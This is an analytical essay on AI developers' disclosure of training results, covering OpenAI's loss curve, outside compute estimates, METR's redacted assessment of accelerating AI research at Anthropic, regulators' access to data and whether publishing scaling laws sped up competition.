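Outsiders couldn't have measured these losses. Companies usually sell access to finished models, and post-training changes the probabilities a model gives each token. Ivanov could calculate losses only because the 19 models he tested were open, and he had to leave out DeepSeek V4 Pro because it didn't fit on his machine.

The most useful discovery was that OpenAI's pretraining had nearly stalled for years and then started improving quickly. This had not shown up in tests of released models, because reinforcement learning kept raising their scores. Outsiders also learned that OpenAI had an internal base model better than any it had released. That gave governments and safety researchers some advance notice, but no indication of which abilities to prepare for.

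OpenAI could have shown the same numbers privately to METR or a government, as Anthropic did with much of the evidence for METR's October assessment, and those readers would also have seen the acceleration. But the recovery explanation, Ord's doubts about code and Ivanov's estimate all appeared within about a week of publication, and came from people who probably wouldn't have been shown the numbers privately. METR could make its comparison with Anthropic only because Kaplan had published too. He said he was responding in kind, so OpenAI's decision seems to have led Anthropic to publish figures it might otherwise have kept private. Mowshowitz had called on Google to publish its losses as well.

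Competitors learned that pretraining still had room to improve. Raschka notes that most attention in the previous year had gone to reinforcement learning, and he welcomed the post as the first real evidence from a closed company that pretraining wasn't plateauing. A rival that was considering spending less on pretraining now has a reason to spend more. It also knows roughly when OpenAI's progress resumed, and that an improvement of 0.15 since GPT-4 came with major results in mathematics.

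The post, however, doesn't explain how to train the models. It omits their size, training data and compute, as well as the changes in method, and a rival can't measure its own models on the same scale without OpenAI's private code. The Chinchilla paper, by comparison, showed laboratories how to get the same loss with about half the compute. Publishing the training compute beside each loss would make the curve far more useful to METR and other forecasters, but it would also reveal to competitors how efficient OpenAI's methods had become.

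## What outside evaluators lose when companies keep training results secret

OpenAI's loss curve surprised people partly because the company had published little about its training since 2023. During that time, anyone outside the leading companies who wanted to check a claim about progress or risk had to guess the unpublished numbers or trust someone who had seen them.

### How disclosure shrank

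In 2020 OpenAI published the size, training tokens and training compute of every version of GPT-3. Google still published the parameter count and training tokens of PaLM, then its largest language model, in April 2022. OpenAI stopped with GPT-4, whose March 2023 technical report left out the model's size, hardware, training compute, data and training method, citing competition and safety. Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, told The Verge that competition was the stronger reason at the time, though he expected that to change. In May 2023 Google withheld the size of PaLM 2.

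OpenAI did promise to share further technical details with outside parties, who would advise it on how to weigh these concerns against the scientific value of openness. So it had some form of confidential disclosure in mind from the start.

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), the third edition of an annual scoring of AI developers, gives companies an average of 40 points out of 100, down from 58 a year earlier. Training data and training compute are among the subjects companies disclose least about. Some of the fall may come from changes to the index, which added new questions and scored Alibaba, DeepSeek and xAI for the first time. But Stanford's AI institute, HAI, also describes companies becoming less open. Meta published the size and token count of Llama 3.1 but released no technical report for Llama 4. Google was so late with its report on Gemini 2.5 that British lawmakers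 questioned whether it had kept its public commitments. AI21 Labs improved, rising from second-to-last place in 2023 to first in 2025 among the developers scored in all three editions.

### Estimating compute from outside

Epoch AI keeps a public database of AI models and estimates the training compute that developers don't publish. If it knows how many parameters a model has and how many tokens it was trained on, it can estimate compute as six times the product of the two (C ≈ 6ND). Otherwise it multiplies the number of chips by the length of the training run, each chip's peak speed and the share of that speed the run achieved. When the chips are unknown too, it can only compare the model with others of similar ability, which is the least reliable method.

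For GPT-4, a leak supplied the inputs. In July 2023 the industry newsletter SemiAnalysis reported that OpenAI had used about 25,000 Nvidia A100 chips for 90 to 100 days, at 32 to 36 percent of their top speed. An A100 performs at most 3.12 × 10^14 operations a second, and 95 days is 8.2 million seconds, so the middle of the range gives:

25,000 × (3.12 × 10^14) × 0.34 × (8.2 × 10^6) ≈ 2.2 × 10^25 FLOP

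According to the same leak, the model used about 280 billion of its parameters for each token and trained on 13 trillion tokens. The 6ND rule then gives 2.2 × 10^25 again. That makes the leak consistent, but doesn't confirm it, since both sets of numbers came from one source. Modest errors in the inputs also multiply:

| | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | 20,000 | 25,000 | 30,000 |
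| Days of training | 80 | 95 | 110 |
| Share of top speed | 25% | 34% | 45% |
| Training compute | 1.1 × 10^25 | 2.2 × 10^25 | 4.0 × 10^25 |

Each input in the table is off by at most a third, yet the highest result is almost four times the lowest. Epoch AI's estimate is 2.1 × 10^25, with a 90 percent interval from roughly 8 × 10^24 to 4 × 10^25. The European threshold of 10^25 lies inside that interval, so an outsider couldn't be quite sure whether GPT-4 was above or below it.

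The training compute of recent Claude models is harder to estimate because outsiders have had to rely on guesses about Anthropic's total supply of chips. Ryan Greenblatt used such guesses to speculate that Mythos took around 10^27 operations to train. Kaplan's December disclosure doesn't refute that figure, since it covered most, but not all, of the year's Claude models. However, Kaplan also wrote that public estimates of those models' training compute had typically been too high. Errors that mostly run in one direction distort a fitted trend more than random errors, which partly cancel out.

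An outsider who estimates that a model took 3 × 10^26 operations to train, when it took 10^26, underestimates the efficiency of its training by a factor of three. If methods improve threefold a year, the estimate misses a full year of progress. Anyone trying to find out whether AI has begun to speed up AI research needs an accurate measure of training efficiency.

### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

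METR's assessment of that question at Anthropic, published on November 5, 2026, relied on the company's own records. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes the arrangement. METR staff equal to about two and a half full-time people worked at the company from August 12 to October 29 and held about fifteen interviews. METR took no payment, though Anthropic supplied free use of its models. The data covered pretraining, reinforcement learning, the compute spent on each, and forecasts for a future model, according to a passage from METR that Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026). (RSI is recursive self-improvement.)

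METR also saw benchmark scores for unreleased models and the dates when most employees got access to them. Someone who follows only public launches would miss these models, which may already be helping to build their successors. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, notes that Anthropic could decline individual requests and that METR neither asked for nor received the chance to try the unreleased models itself.

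Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The public part of the evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index (AECI).

| Basis | Pace compared with the earlier period |
|---|---|
| METR's overall judgment | About 2 times; 1.3 or 3 would not have surprised the team |
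| Main analysis of AECI scores | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Other ways of analyzing the scores | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| With models from all developers included | 1.4 times |

The interval in the second row covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. It leaves out the choice of models and the assumptions about task difficulty, and METR thought most of the alternatives fitted about equally well. METR suggests that the figure in the last row may be lower because the index underrated Anthropic's earlier models, or because the company tunes its models to benchmarks less than others do.

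METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80 percent of the acceleration by October 2026, though other factors had probably mattered a good deal in late 2025. In informal polls, Anthropic's staff estimated that AI had boosted their own work about twelvefold. METR treated this as very loose evidence, since a researcher who sets up experiments faster may still have to wait for chips to run them.

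### What Anthropic removed

Anthropic had the right to redact anything that wasn't already public. METR could disclose that Anthropic had redacted material and whether a finding depended on it. Bot Mutiny lists what METR saw but couldn't describe: important intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts.

Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder who oversees its Responsible Scaling Policy, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. He argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other laboratories how to go faster. This is plausible, because a rival that knew which problems were slowing Anthropic down and which methods had worked would have much of a research plan. But Anthropic alone decided what to remove. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani,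 2026) reports that the company was also preparing to sell shares to the public that month. The sale gave it another reason to care how the assessment read, and although there is no sign that this affected the redactions, an outsider cannot rule it out.

In the public version of its August Risk Report, Anthropic told readers that AI had sped up its research considerably, though less than twofold. Brinsa compares this with the private version, which gave a more specific central estimate of just below two. Anthropic thought that estimate was more likely too high than too low, but added that an overall speedup of more than twofold seemed plausible. METR calculated a figure of 1.97 from one of the private indicators.

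The difference matters because a doubled pace is part of Anthropic's own threshold for AI that automates AI research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the mid-July models was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Cotra reports that by November Anthropic was telling prospective investors it "may imminently meet" the threshold for dramatic acceleration, though she interpreted METR's assessment to mean that the company had already met it.

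### The dispute over the trend

Readers of the assessment had little more than a graph of AECI scores by date, and they soon drew different lines through it. Mowshowitz points out that the public models alone could be explained by a one-time jump with Claude Mythos Preview and an otherwise unchanged pace. The unreleased models are hard to reconcile with that explanation, and including them raised an earlier estimate of the speed-up from about 1.7 to 1.9.

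The pseudonymous dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, agrees that a jump alone doesn't fit, but finds that a jump followed by a pace 1.63 times the old one fits quite well. This is hard to distinguish on the graph from a doubled pace with no jump. Suppose the score used to rise by 15 points a year. At double the pace, it gains 30 points in a year. A jump of 6 points (Anthropic had placed Mythos Preview 5.8 points above its earlier trend) plus 24 points from a pace 1.6 times the old one also gives 30. The difference appears only in the following year, when the score would rise by another 30 points at the doubled pace, but by 24 at the slower one.

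A more basic objection is that Anthropic may simply have been late to large-scale reinforcement learning, as the writer nostalgebraist suspects. Nostalgebraist observes that OpenAI's and Anthropic's scores each sped up once, about a year apart, rather than the industry's best scores speeding up twice. People attributed OpenAI's speedup to reasoning models and Anthropic's to AI doing research, although the two look alike. Epoch AI found that reasoning models improve two to three times as fast as others, so a late switch could by itself double the pace of improvement, which is about the speedup METR measured.

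METR's finding about compute doesn't resolve this objection, because a company can move chips from pretraining to reinforcement learning while its total training compute grows at the usual rate. A record of how much compute Anthropic used for reinforcement learning each quarter would help, and METR saw data of that kind. METR evidently still thought that AI was the main cause by October 2026, but Anthropic redacted METR's reasons. dprkay highlights a quotation from one Anthropic researcher whose favored interpretation appears in the published text only as "[redacted non-AI factor]".

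The late-adoption account explains the timing of the break well. It would fit less well if Anthropic's pace kept rising, because a single change of method should raise the pace only once. dprkay also suggests that the speed-up was closer to 1.5-fold for much of 2026 and reached twofold only recently, which would mean the pace rose more than once. The published data points are too few and too noisy to test this.

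OpenAI's data on its own research gave the skeptics firmer evidence. Grendel1209 (2026) notes in *Grendel1209's Shortform* that OpenAI researchers' use of coding tools had risen about 900 percent since July, while the number of experiments per researcher had almost leveled off. If AI had doubled the pace at Anthropic, OpenAI should have seen a large effect too, since its models are nearly as good. This counts somewhat against METR's conclusion. But researchers can also make faster progress by choosing better experiments, and OpenAI's loss figures, released a few days later, do show faster progress in pretraining.

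### What companies must tell regulators

European law already gives officials some of the numbers that outsiders lack. Under the AI Act, the provider of a general-purpose model must keep technical documentation for the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that enforces these rules. The documentation covers the model's architecture, parameter count, training process, data, training compute and training time. The provider must hand it over on request, and officials must protect trade secrets. If officials can't tell from the documents whether a provider is complying, the Office can demand more information or evaluate the model itself. An official could therefore get one figure for a newer model, instead of a table of guesses like the one for GPT-4. But the required documentation doesn't specifically include loss curves or estimates of algorithmic progress, which the argument about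 Anthropic depends on.

California's SB 53 requires large frontier developers to send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using their models internally, normally every three months. They must also report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours to a suitable authority if people are in imminent danger. These reports are confidential. The state could learn from them about risks from models the public has never heard of, but SB 53 doesn't require developers to report a model's size, training compute or loss. Developers may also redact trade secrets from the safety documents they publish, as long as they describe and justify the redactions where possible and keep the full text for five years.

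### The case for embedded evaluators

In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic argues for a middle course between secrecy and full publication. The company says it wants to be publicly accountable but can't publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help malicious actors and some, such as compute and training details, is commercially sensitive. It has therefore begun to give a METR team access similar to an employee's, and is also working with SecureBio and Accenture. The evaluators are to publish evidence and reasoned conclusions.

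The terms for outside evaluators have improved. When Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, they saw only the internal report, and Anthropic could have vetoed the whole review, though it made no redactions. For the November assessment, METR had far more data and sole control of its conclusions, but in return the public could not see most of the evidence.

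Evaluators have also used private access to disagree in public. In May, METR (2026) wrote that Anthropic's February Risk Report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research. It criticized the sample size and framing of a staff survey, and said the overall argument overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before fully automating it. The private material listed in METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* included an internal review of the report, some results from monitoring for faster research, and five passages missing from the public version. The outcome was close to what the middle course is supposed to achieve, because Anthropic's readers learned that its reasoning was weak, while a competitor could learn almost nothing useful from the criticism.

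However, the evaluator needs the company's permission. Partway through the autumn assessment, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its compute between capabilities and safety, before METR had reached a conclusion. METR acknowledged that criticizing redactions could affect its future access. The pool of experts is also small enough to create conflicts of interest. One member of the team had declined a job offer from Anthropic, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed the member's work. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, takes the assessment's central finding seriously but asks what a meaningful independent evaluation would require. A legal right of access, like the AI Office's, would at least stop a company from withdrawing its cooperation.

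### Why private oversight still needs public science

In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but was speaking for herself, argues that talk of verifying and auditing is premature. Companies don't make standardized claims about risk that somebody could check, and researchers have no settled way to measure whether a powerful system might try to undermine human control. AI evaluators have no equivalent of the public accounting rules that financial auditors use to check private accounts. Cotra doubts that anyone can develop such rules if the evidence stays secret and outsiders see only experts' judgments.

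Regulators have the same problem because they rely on the same science and often the same people. METR gives technical assistance to the European AI Office and works with the UK's AI Security Institute. The main number in its Anthropic assessment comes from an adapted version of an index that Epoch AI developed in public. If METR has misread the cause of the acceleration, an official who relies on METR will probably repeat the mistake, and the outsiders most likely to notice it have not seen the data. Mowshowitz wants Congress to obtain the full assessment, by subpoena if necessary. That would give the evidence to people with power over the company, but few of them could reanalyze it.

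How much outside evaluators lose to secrecy depends on the question. A model's training compute is a single number, and one competent official can check whether it exceeds a legal threshold. But whether AI is driving Anthropic's progress is a matter of interpretation on which the company's own researchers disagree, so objections from people like nostalgebraist are much more useful there.

Companies could publish the redacted evidence after a delay, when it would help rivals less. But METR's main estimate is that Anthropic now makes as much progress in one year as it used to make in about two, so evidence old enough not to harm the company might come too late to serve as a warning.

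## How far the same publications sped up competition

Anthropic redacted METR's evidence because rivals could have used it to speed up their own work. OpenAI in 2020 and DeepMind in 2022 published their main scaling results in full, long enough ago to see how rivals used them.

Such papers can speed up competitors by persuading companies and investors that a much larger model is worth paying for, and by showing a developer that has already decided to build one how to spend the money. Ganguli and colleagues noted in 2022 that a predictable loss encourages investment. OpenAI's 2020 paper sped up competitors mostly by persuasion, since its advice on spending turned out to be wrong. The Chinchilla paper mostly gave advice on spending.

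### Who followed GPT-3, and how quickly

The most detailed evidence on persuasion comes from Ben Cottier's case studies in Rethink Priorities' *Understanding the diffusion of large language models*. Cottier spent about 500 hours in 2022 tracing how models like GPT-3 spread and consulted about 30 experts. He counted a model as GPT-3-like if it predicted text, used all its parameters for every token and took at least 10^23 FLOP to train.

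| Date | Event | Months after the GPT-3 paper |
|---|---|---|
| January 2020 | OpenAI publishes its scaling laws | 4 before |
| May 2020 | OpenAI publishes the GPT-3 paper | 0 |
| December 2020 | DeepMind finishes training Gopher but doesn't announce it | 7 |
| May 2021 | The South Korean company Naver announces HyperCLOVA, the first publicly known rival | 12 |
| December 2021 | DeepMind publishes the Gopher paper | 18 |
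| May 2022 | Meta releases OPT-175B, the first successful attempt to copy GPT-3 | 23 |

Nine other GPT-3-like models appeared before Meta's copy. Cottier was 85 percent confident that all nine came from companies that did machine learning research and had more than $10 million, or from such companies working with a university or government.

Money was the main obstacle. Cottier estimates that OpenAI spent about $49 million on computing for GPT-3, including failed runs and early experiments, though his 90 percent interval runs from $15 million to $130 million. Meta spent about $6 million two years later, helped by newer chips and software that others had released. The next obstacle was finding engineers who could keep a training run going across hundreds of chips. EleutherAI, a volunteer research group, tried to copy GPT-3 from the published paper but couldn't get enough chips.

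DeepMind and Google already had the chips, the data and the engineers, but Cottier concludes that they were not convinced that such models would be useful or that the benefits of scaling were so predictable. If he is right, publication removed the last obstacle for the two laboratories best able to compete with OpenAI.

He estimates that GPT-3 sped up their work on large language models by six months, with a 90 percent interval of 1 to 18 months. He gives the same figure for how long anyone else would have taken to discover a model like GPT-3 or the scaling laws behind it if OpenAI had published neither.

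The six months started from an estimate of how early GPT-3 arrived. Cottier combined three guesses about when people in the field would have expected a model of that size:

| Basis of the guess | Months later than GPT-3 | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Average trend in training compute | 25 | 30% |
| Upper edge of that trend | 2 | 50% |
| Opinion of one researcher | 12 | 20% |

The weighted average is 11 months. He then lowered it to six, partly because Google and others had been getting more interested in language models since 2018. The guesses differ by a factor of twelve and the weights are his own judgment, so six months is only an informed guess.

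His interviewees gave different accounts of how much GPT-3 sped up other developers. Geoffrey Irving, a researcher at DeepMind, said that colleagues had started scaling up language models before GPT-3 came out, but that GPT-3 "did add an organizational push". A researcher at a safety laboratory thought GPT-3 had moved other companies ahead by about a year. Iulia Turc, a former Google engineer, thought GPT-3 was impressive engineering but not surprising, and that somebody else would eventually have reached the same scale.

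### The paper, the model and the demonstrations

All these people were discussing GPT-3, and none of them singled out the scaling laws paper. OpenAI had published the laws four months before the GPT-3 paper, and no rival announced a model of GPT-3's size until Naver did more than a year later. Cottier estimates that OpenAI finished training GPT-3 in October 2019, before it published the laws, so it was acting on private results.

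The GPT-3 paper had little public effect at first. OpenAI deliberately wrote it in a dull style and skipped its usual blog post. Search interest stayed at 1 to 2 percent of its eventual peak for about six weeks, then rose sharply in mid-July when early users posted working code the model had written. As a share of all searches, interest was highest in China. Cottier ranks the publicity around GPT-3 as the biggest accelerating factor in his cases, ahead of donated computing power and free software for training large models.

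The scaling laws probably mattered more to specialists, because they helped them interpret GPT-3, which on its own could have been a lucky result. A research director who had also seen the 2020 curves could treat GPT-3 as one point on a line and estimate the loss of a model ten times larger. Nobody has measured how much this added to competition, and it would be hard to measure because the same people read both papers within a few months.

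### What investors say moved them

Microsoft is the best-documented case, because its chief executive, Satya Nadella, has explained the company's bet on OpenAI many times. His explanations differ.

The earliest record is a June 2019 email exchange, Nadella and Scott (2019), *Thoughts on OpenAI*, which later became a court exhibit. Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, explains that he had dismissed the big AI laboratories while they competed at games, but changed his mind when they used the same infrastructure for language. Microsoft had taken about six months to reproduce BERT-large, a Google language model with 340 million parameters, even though Google had published the design. Scott thought Microsoft was years behind in scale. Nadella forwarded the email to the finance chief, saying it explained well why he wanted to go ahead. Confino (2024) describes the exchange as the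 start of Microsoft's AI investment.

Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI that year. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2025) reports in *Microsoft CEO Satya Nadella says Bill Gates told him his big bet* that Bill Gates expected the company to lose the money. OpenAI did not publish its scaling laws until the following January, so the publication can't have caused this investment. Fear of Google better explains it, at least in Scott's case.

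Yet in a 2026 interview with Latent Space, Nadella traced his own interest to "the scaling laws paper" and linked it to OpenAI's plan to put a lot of computing power into Transformers. He may have misremembered the order of events. He may also have seen the results early, since OpenAI's researchers had them in 2019 and had a strong reason to show them to a prospective investor. In that case, the finding influenced Microsoft through a private briefing, and publication wasn't needed.

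In other interviews, Nadella has credited different influences. He told WIRED, in an exchange that OnMSFT reproduces, that he became a believer when GPT-3 turned out to be good at coding without special training for it. Madrona's *The Bet That Changed Everything* cites early demonstrations of Codex, OpenAI's programming model, and OpenAI's turn from reinforcement learning to language. GeekWire says a 2021 paper by Sébastien Bubeck of Microsoft and Mark Sellke of Harvard helped persuade Nadella and his colleagues to spend billions more on data centers. That paper argues mathematically that models need far more parameters than people had assumed. It contains no fitted curve of loss against compute, so Microsoft's leaders might have found a published argument for size even if OpenAI had kept its results private.

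The general idea does seem to have lasted. Nadella, talking to the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel about who will profit from AI, assumed that intelligence is the logarithm of compute and concluded that the companies with the largest data centers would do well. His assumption is a loose version of the 2020 finding, and by then it had become common in business planning.

The Chinese AI company DeepSeek is a more worrying case for anyone who wanted the number of competitors to stay small. Fortune (2025) reports that its founder, Liang Wenfeng, began buying thousands of Nvidia chips in 2021, while he ran a hedge fund. He talked of building a cluster of 10,000 chips, and a business partner recalls that nobody took him seriously because such projects seemed possible only for giants like Alibaba. ChatGPT can't have prompted the first purchases, since it came out in November 2022. GPT-3 and the scaling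 papers may have, but the report doesn't give his reasons.

In an interview that MR Online published in translation, Liang has since complained that Chinese companies treated scaling laws like Moore's law, as progress "falling from the sky", when Western-led researchers had done the work. He was calling for China to contribute more, but his remark also amounts to a leading competitor saying that his country's industry had been relying on published results. At a fundraising meeting that The Low Down transcribed, he told investors that he saw no ceiling to the scaling of language models.

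ChatGPT also sped up competition, separately from the papers. *Just Pivot to AI*, a forum post from soon after ChatGPT's release, claims that Meta's research laboratory did not believe scaling up existing methods could produce AI smarter than humans until ChatGPT came out. Meta had built OPT-175B six months before ChatGPT, so its researchers already knew how to scale. If the post is right about Meta, the papers were enough to start a research project, but it took a popular product to change the company's priorities.

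### What Chinchilla changed

The effect of the 2022 paper is easier to see, because it recommended a specific ratio of about 20 training tokens per parameter. The table gives this ratio for models whose developers published both the number of training tokens and the number of parameters.

| Model | Published | Parameters | Training tokens | Tokens per parameter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | May 2020 | 175 billion | 300 billion | 1.7 |
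| Gopher | December 2021 | 280 billion | 300 billion | 1.1 |
| Chinchilla | March 2022 | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 20 |
| PaLM | April 2022 | 540 billion | 780 billion | 1.4 |
| LLaMA 65B | February 2023 | 65 billion | 1.4 trillion | 22 |
| Falcon 180B | September 2023 | 180 billion | 3.5 trillion | 19 |
| Llama 3 8B | April 2024 | 8 billion | 15 trillion | 1,900 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | July 2024 | 405 billion | 15.6 trillion | 39 |

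Google had designed PaLM before the Chinchilla paper came out. The later large models in the table used at least ten times as much text per parameter as PaLM. In its LLaMA paper, Meta started from DeepMind's rule but argued for training smaller models for longer than the rule recommends, because they cost less to run. Meta took this approach to an extreme with Llama 3 8B.

Later developers borrowed DeepMind's method more than its numerical results. Meta repeated DeepMind's fixed-compute experiment to choose the size of Llama 3.1 405B, and estimated that about 402 billion parameters would be best for its budget. DeepSeek also fitted its own scaling laws in its first language model paper, from January 2024, and concluded that with better data, more of any extra compute should go into a larger model.

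Rethink Priorities estimates that the rule reduces the compute needed to train a model as good as GPT-3 about threefold. DeepMind's original constants also give a factor of 3.0. With the corrected formula, however, a balanced model with 41 billion parameters, trained on 0.78 trillion tokens, matches GPT-3's predicted loss at 1.9 × 10^23 FLOP. GPT-3 used 3.15 × 10^23 FLOP, so the saving is only 1.6-fold, compared with about twofold for Gopher.

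If algorithms become three to six times more efficient each year, a 1.6- to 2-fold saving in training computation is worth three to eight months of progress. This is the most one laboratory could have gained in training efficiency, because it assumes the laboratory would otherwise have kept using the old rule for that whole period. The new rule reduced the computation needed to run models even more than the computation needed to train them. The balanced model has less than a quarter of GPT-3's parameters, so each answer takes less than a quarter as much computation. For a company trying to sell access to its models, this may have been the more valuable saving.

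The table omits OpenAI, the most important competitor. The leaked figures for GPT-4 imply a ratio of 46, so OpenAI had abandoned the 2020 rule by the time it trained that model. Outsiders can't tell whether it learned to do so from DeepMind or from its own experiments.

Smaller developers may have benefited more from other kinds of openness. Cottier ranks free training software, such as Nvidia's Megatron-LM, as the most important technical help developers got from each other, followed by details in research papers. He estimates that published settings for a model like GPT-3, such as how quickly it adjusts its parameters, reduce the compute needed to copy it by about 8 percent. That is far less than the saving from Chinchilla, but developers released such details with every model he studied.

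### Were others about to find the same things?

The case that these publications sped up competition only slightly depends largely on how close other laboratories were to the same results. They were close to the basic finding. Hestness and colleagues had published power laws for deep learning in 2017, and companies were training larger language models every few months. Paul Christiano, who founded the organization that METR grew out of, gives an example of how quickly people can rediscover an idea. Before it trained GPT-3, OpenAI had discussed internally that a model does better if it writes out its reasoning first. Several people found this independently within two months of GPT-3's release.

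In Cottier's timeline, however, no rival announced such a model for a year after GPT-3. If any rival had already been close to building one, it should have announced it within a few months. A year was long enough to start and finish a project from scratch, so most of the rival projects probably began after GPT-3 and because of it. Google also had the means to find the Chinchilla rule, and DeepMind belonged to the same parent company, yet Google still trained PaLM at 1.4 tokens per parameter.

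A laboratory that gained six months in 2020 did not necessarily bring dangerous AI six months closer. Holden Karnofsky made this point about ChatGPT in 2023, arguing that well-funded companies were already moving nearly as fast as they could and that later models would have attracted the same investors whenever ChatGPT came out. His critics answered that an early gain compounds, because it brings in talent, chip orders and eventually AI tools that speed up research. Chip factories take years to build, which supports Karnofsky's argument in the short run. Over several years the critics have a better case, since a factory ordered earlier also opens earlier.

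The evidence suggests that GPT-3 and its demonstrations sped up DeepMind and Google by some months, and that the scaling laws paper contributed to this, though nobody can separate out how much. Chinchilla had a more definite effect, but it was a one-time improvement, and developers would have found at least some of it themselves.

### Was it reckless to spread the idea?

*Just Pivot to AI* takes the harshest view, that as long as few people believed in scaling, doing anything that might convince more of them was extremely risky and very unethical. This argument rests on the premises that disbelief was holding back well-funded organizations, that nobody can undo belief once it spreads, and that the world needed the extra time. Cottier's finding about DeepMind and Google supports the first premise. Toby Shevlane, who studied OpenAI's release decisions, also reported that some researchers who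 worried about AI risk considered the GPT-3 paper more dangerous than access to the model, because the paper showed onlookers what scale could do.

The best reply to this argument is in the post itself, which says that the proof had been public for years and that most people ignored it until ChatGPT. If so, the papers did little harm and the products are to blame. The post partly accepts this, since it objects to the whole effort to convince people, including OpenAI's releases. By the time of writing, its author thought the secret was out and no longer objected to working on AI projects.

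Others hold that nobody could have kept the secret, because the evidence was available to anyone with enough chips and a successful model reveals the idea even without a paper. Turc, for example, remarked that somebody would have reached GPT-3's scale anyway. People at OpenAI acted on a similar belief. A senior member of staff told Shevlane that the company had delayed the GPT-3 paper partly out of concern about advanced AI, and described the fear that a rival would publish first.

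Even a finding that will eventually come out can be kept secret for months. Cottier estimates that OpenAI held back the GPT-3 paper for four months longer than necessary, and DeepMind the Gopher paper for nine, and he thinks both delays slowed the spread of such models. The belief that other laboratories won't wait can also be self-fulfilling. If every laboratory publishes or builds because it expects the others to, each can cite the race as its reason without having tested whether the others would have waited. Cottier suggested that the leading developers talk privately about which findings to withhold. He gave such talks a 20 percent chance of keeping back one insight a year as important as Chinchilla's.

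Christiano defends openness on different grounds. In 2023 he argued that accurate public knowledge of what language models can do lowers the risk from AI by more than it speeds up AI. His wild guess, as he called it, was that the benefits were 5 to 10 times the costs. He reasoned that:

- The worst outcomes in the next few years would come from surprise, when developers or governments underestimate a system.
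- People who build models already know what they can do, so publication mostly informs everyone else.
- The most enthusiastic developers were already short of chips and trained staff, so convincing more people would add little speed.
- Some of the speed gained now comes off later progress, because developers use up the easy improvements sooner. For work on AI agents, he guessed that a day gained now costs half a day later.

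Ajeya Cotra checked how widely others shared this view before she launched two Open Philanthropy grant programs for measuring AI capabilities. She consulted 47 experienced people working on AI risk, telling them that she expected the work to bring superhuman AI closer but thought the benefits were worth it. Of the 30 who replied, 25 were positive or leaned that way, one leaned negative and four had no idea. But 11 of the 30 described their first reaction as torn. Cotra also chose whom to ask, and a critic pointed out that she had a lot of influence over funding in the field and that the answers weren't anonymous.

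Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute was one of the four without a view, and his objection is the strongest. He thought measurement might give people a false sense of security and that nobody had a workable plan for what to do once dangerous abilities appeared.

Christiano was also not discussing scaling laws, and his argument fits them less well than it fits test results, which give outsiders information that developers already have. The Chinchilla paper gave developers new information that they could use the same week. The 2020 paper lies in between, because it both informed forecasters and persuaded laboratories. Christiano's point about repayment is weaker here too. He expected repayment from better software but thought that growth in the supply of computing hardware had the opposite effect, and scaling laws mainly encourage people to buy more hardware.

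Publishing figures that show where a company stands, such as OpenAI's loss curve, may make a race safer or more dangerous. Game theorists have modeled races in which companies may or may not know each other's position. In their models, revealing positions is safer than keeping them private when extra investment only modestly improves a company's chance of winning. It is more dangerous when a small lead nearly guarantees victory, because a company that knows it is slightly behind will cut safety to catch up. People disagree about whether AI is that kind of race.

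### A break-even example

The disagreement has a simple arithmetical core. Publication brings dangerous capabilities forward by some number of months and protective measures forward by another. The protective months count only if the measures work, and only if nothing else would have prompted them just as soon, such as a private briefing or a frightening product. So:

net gain = (months of earlier protection × chance it works × chance it would not have come anyway) − months of earlier danger

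The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose a paper brings dangerous capabilities forward by 4 months and protective measures forward by 10 months. The measures have a 60 percent chance of working and a 50 percent chance that they would not have come anyway. The benefit is 10 × 0.6 × 0.5, or 3 months, for a net loss of 1 month. The table shows how much each input would have to change, with the others unchanged, for the paper to break even.

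| Input | Assumed value | Value needed to break even |
|---|---|---|
| Months of earlier danger | 4 | 3 |
| Months of earlier protection | 10 | 13.3 |
| Chance that the measures work | 60% | 80% |
| Chance that they would not have come anyway | 50% | 67% |

Each input would have to change by about the same proportion to flip the sign of the result, so the sign depends on whichever input is most uncertain. In the cases so far, that is usually the share of the credit that publication deserves. The companies could have set their testing intervals from private data, so publication may deserve only 5 percent of the credit for those. The benefit then falls to 0.3 months, and the paper does net harm even if it speeds up dangerous capabilities by only a month. Outsiders could not have analyzed OpenAI's loss curve without seeing it, so publication may deserve 90 percent of the credit for that analysis.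 The benefit is then 5.4 months, for a net gain of 1.4 months. The next most uncertain input is how much sooner dangerous capabilities arrive, since Cottier's own range for GPT-3 is 1 to 18 months.

Publishing can do net harm even if a rival was about to find the same thing, so this common defense of publishing is weaker than people expect. Suppose a rival would have published soon enough to halve both effects. Publishing first then brings danger forward by 2 months and protection by 5, for a benefit of 1.5 months and a net loss of half a month. The rival's impending paper reduces the harm but doesn't eliminate it, because that paper would have brought the same protection.

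By contrast, the later slowdown that Christiano describes can turn the loss into a gain. If it cancels half of the 4-month acceleration, the lasting acceleration is 2 months and the result is a gain of 1 month. The example also treats a month of protection as worth a month of delay. Someone who thinks safety researchers will get much more done once they have powerful models to study would value the later months more, and would accept more acceleration today in exchange for them.
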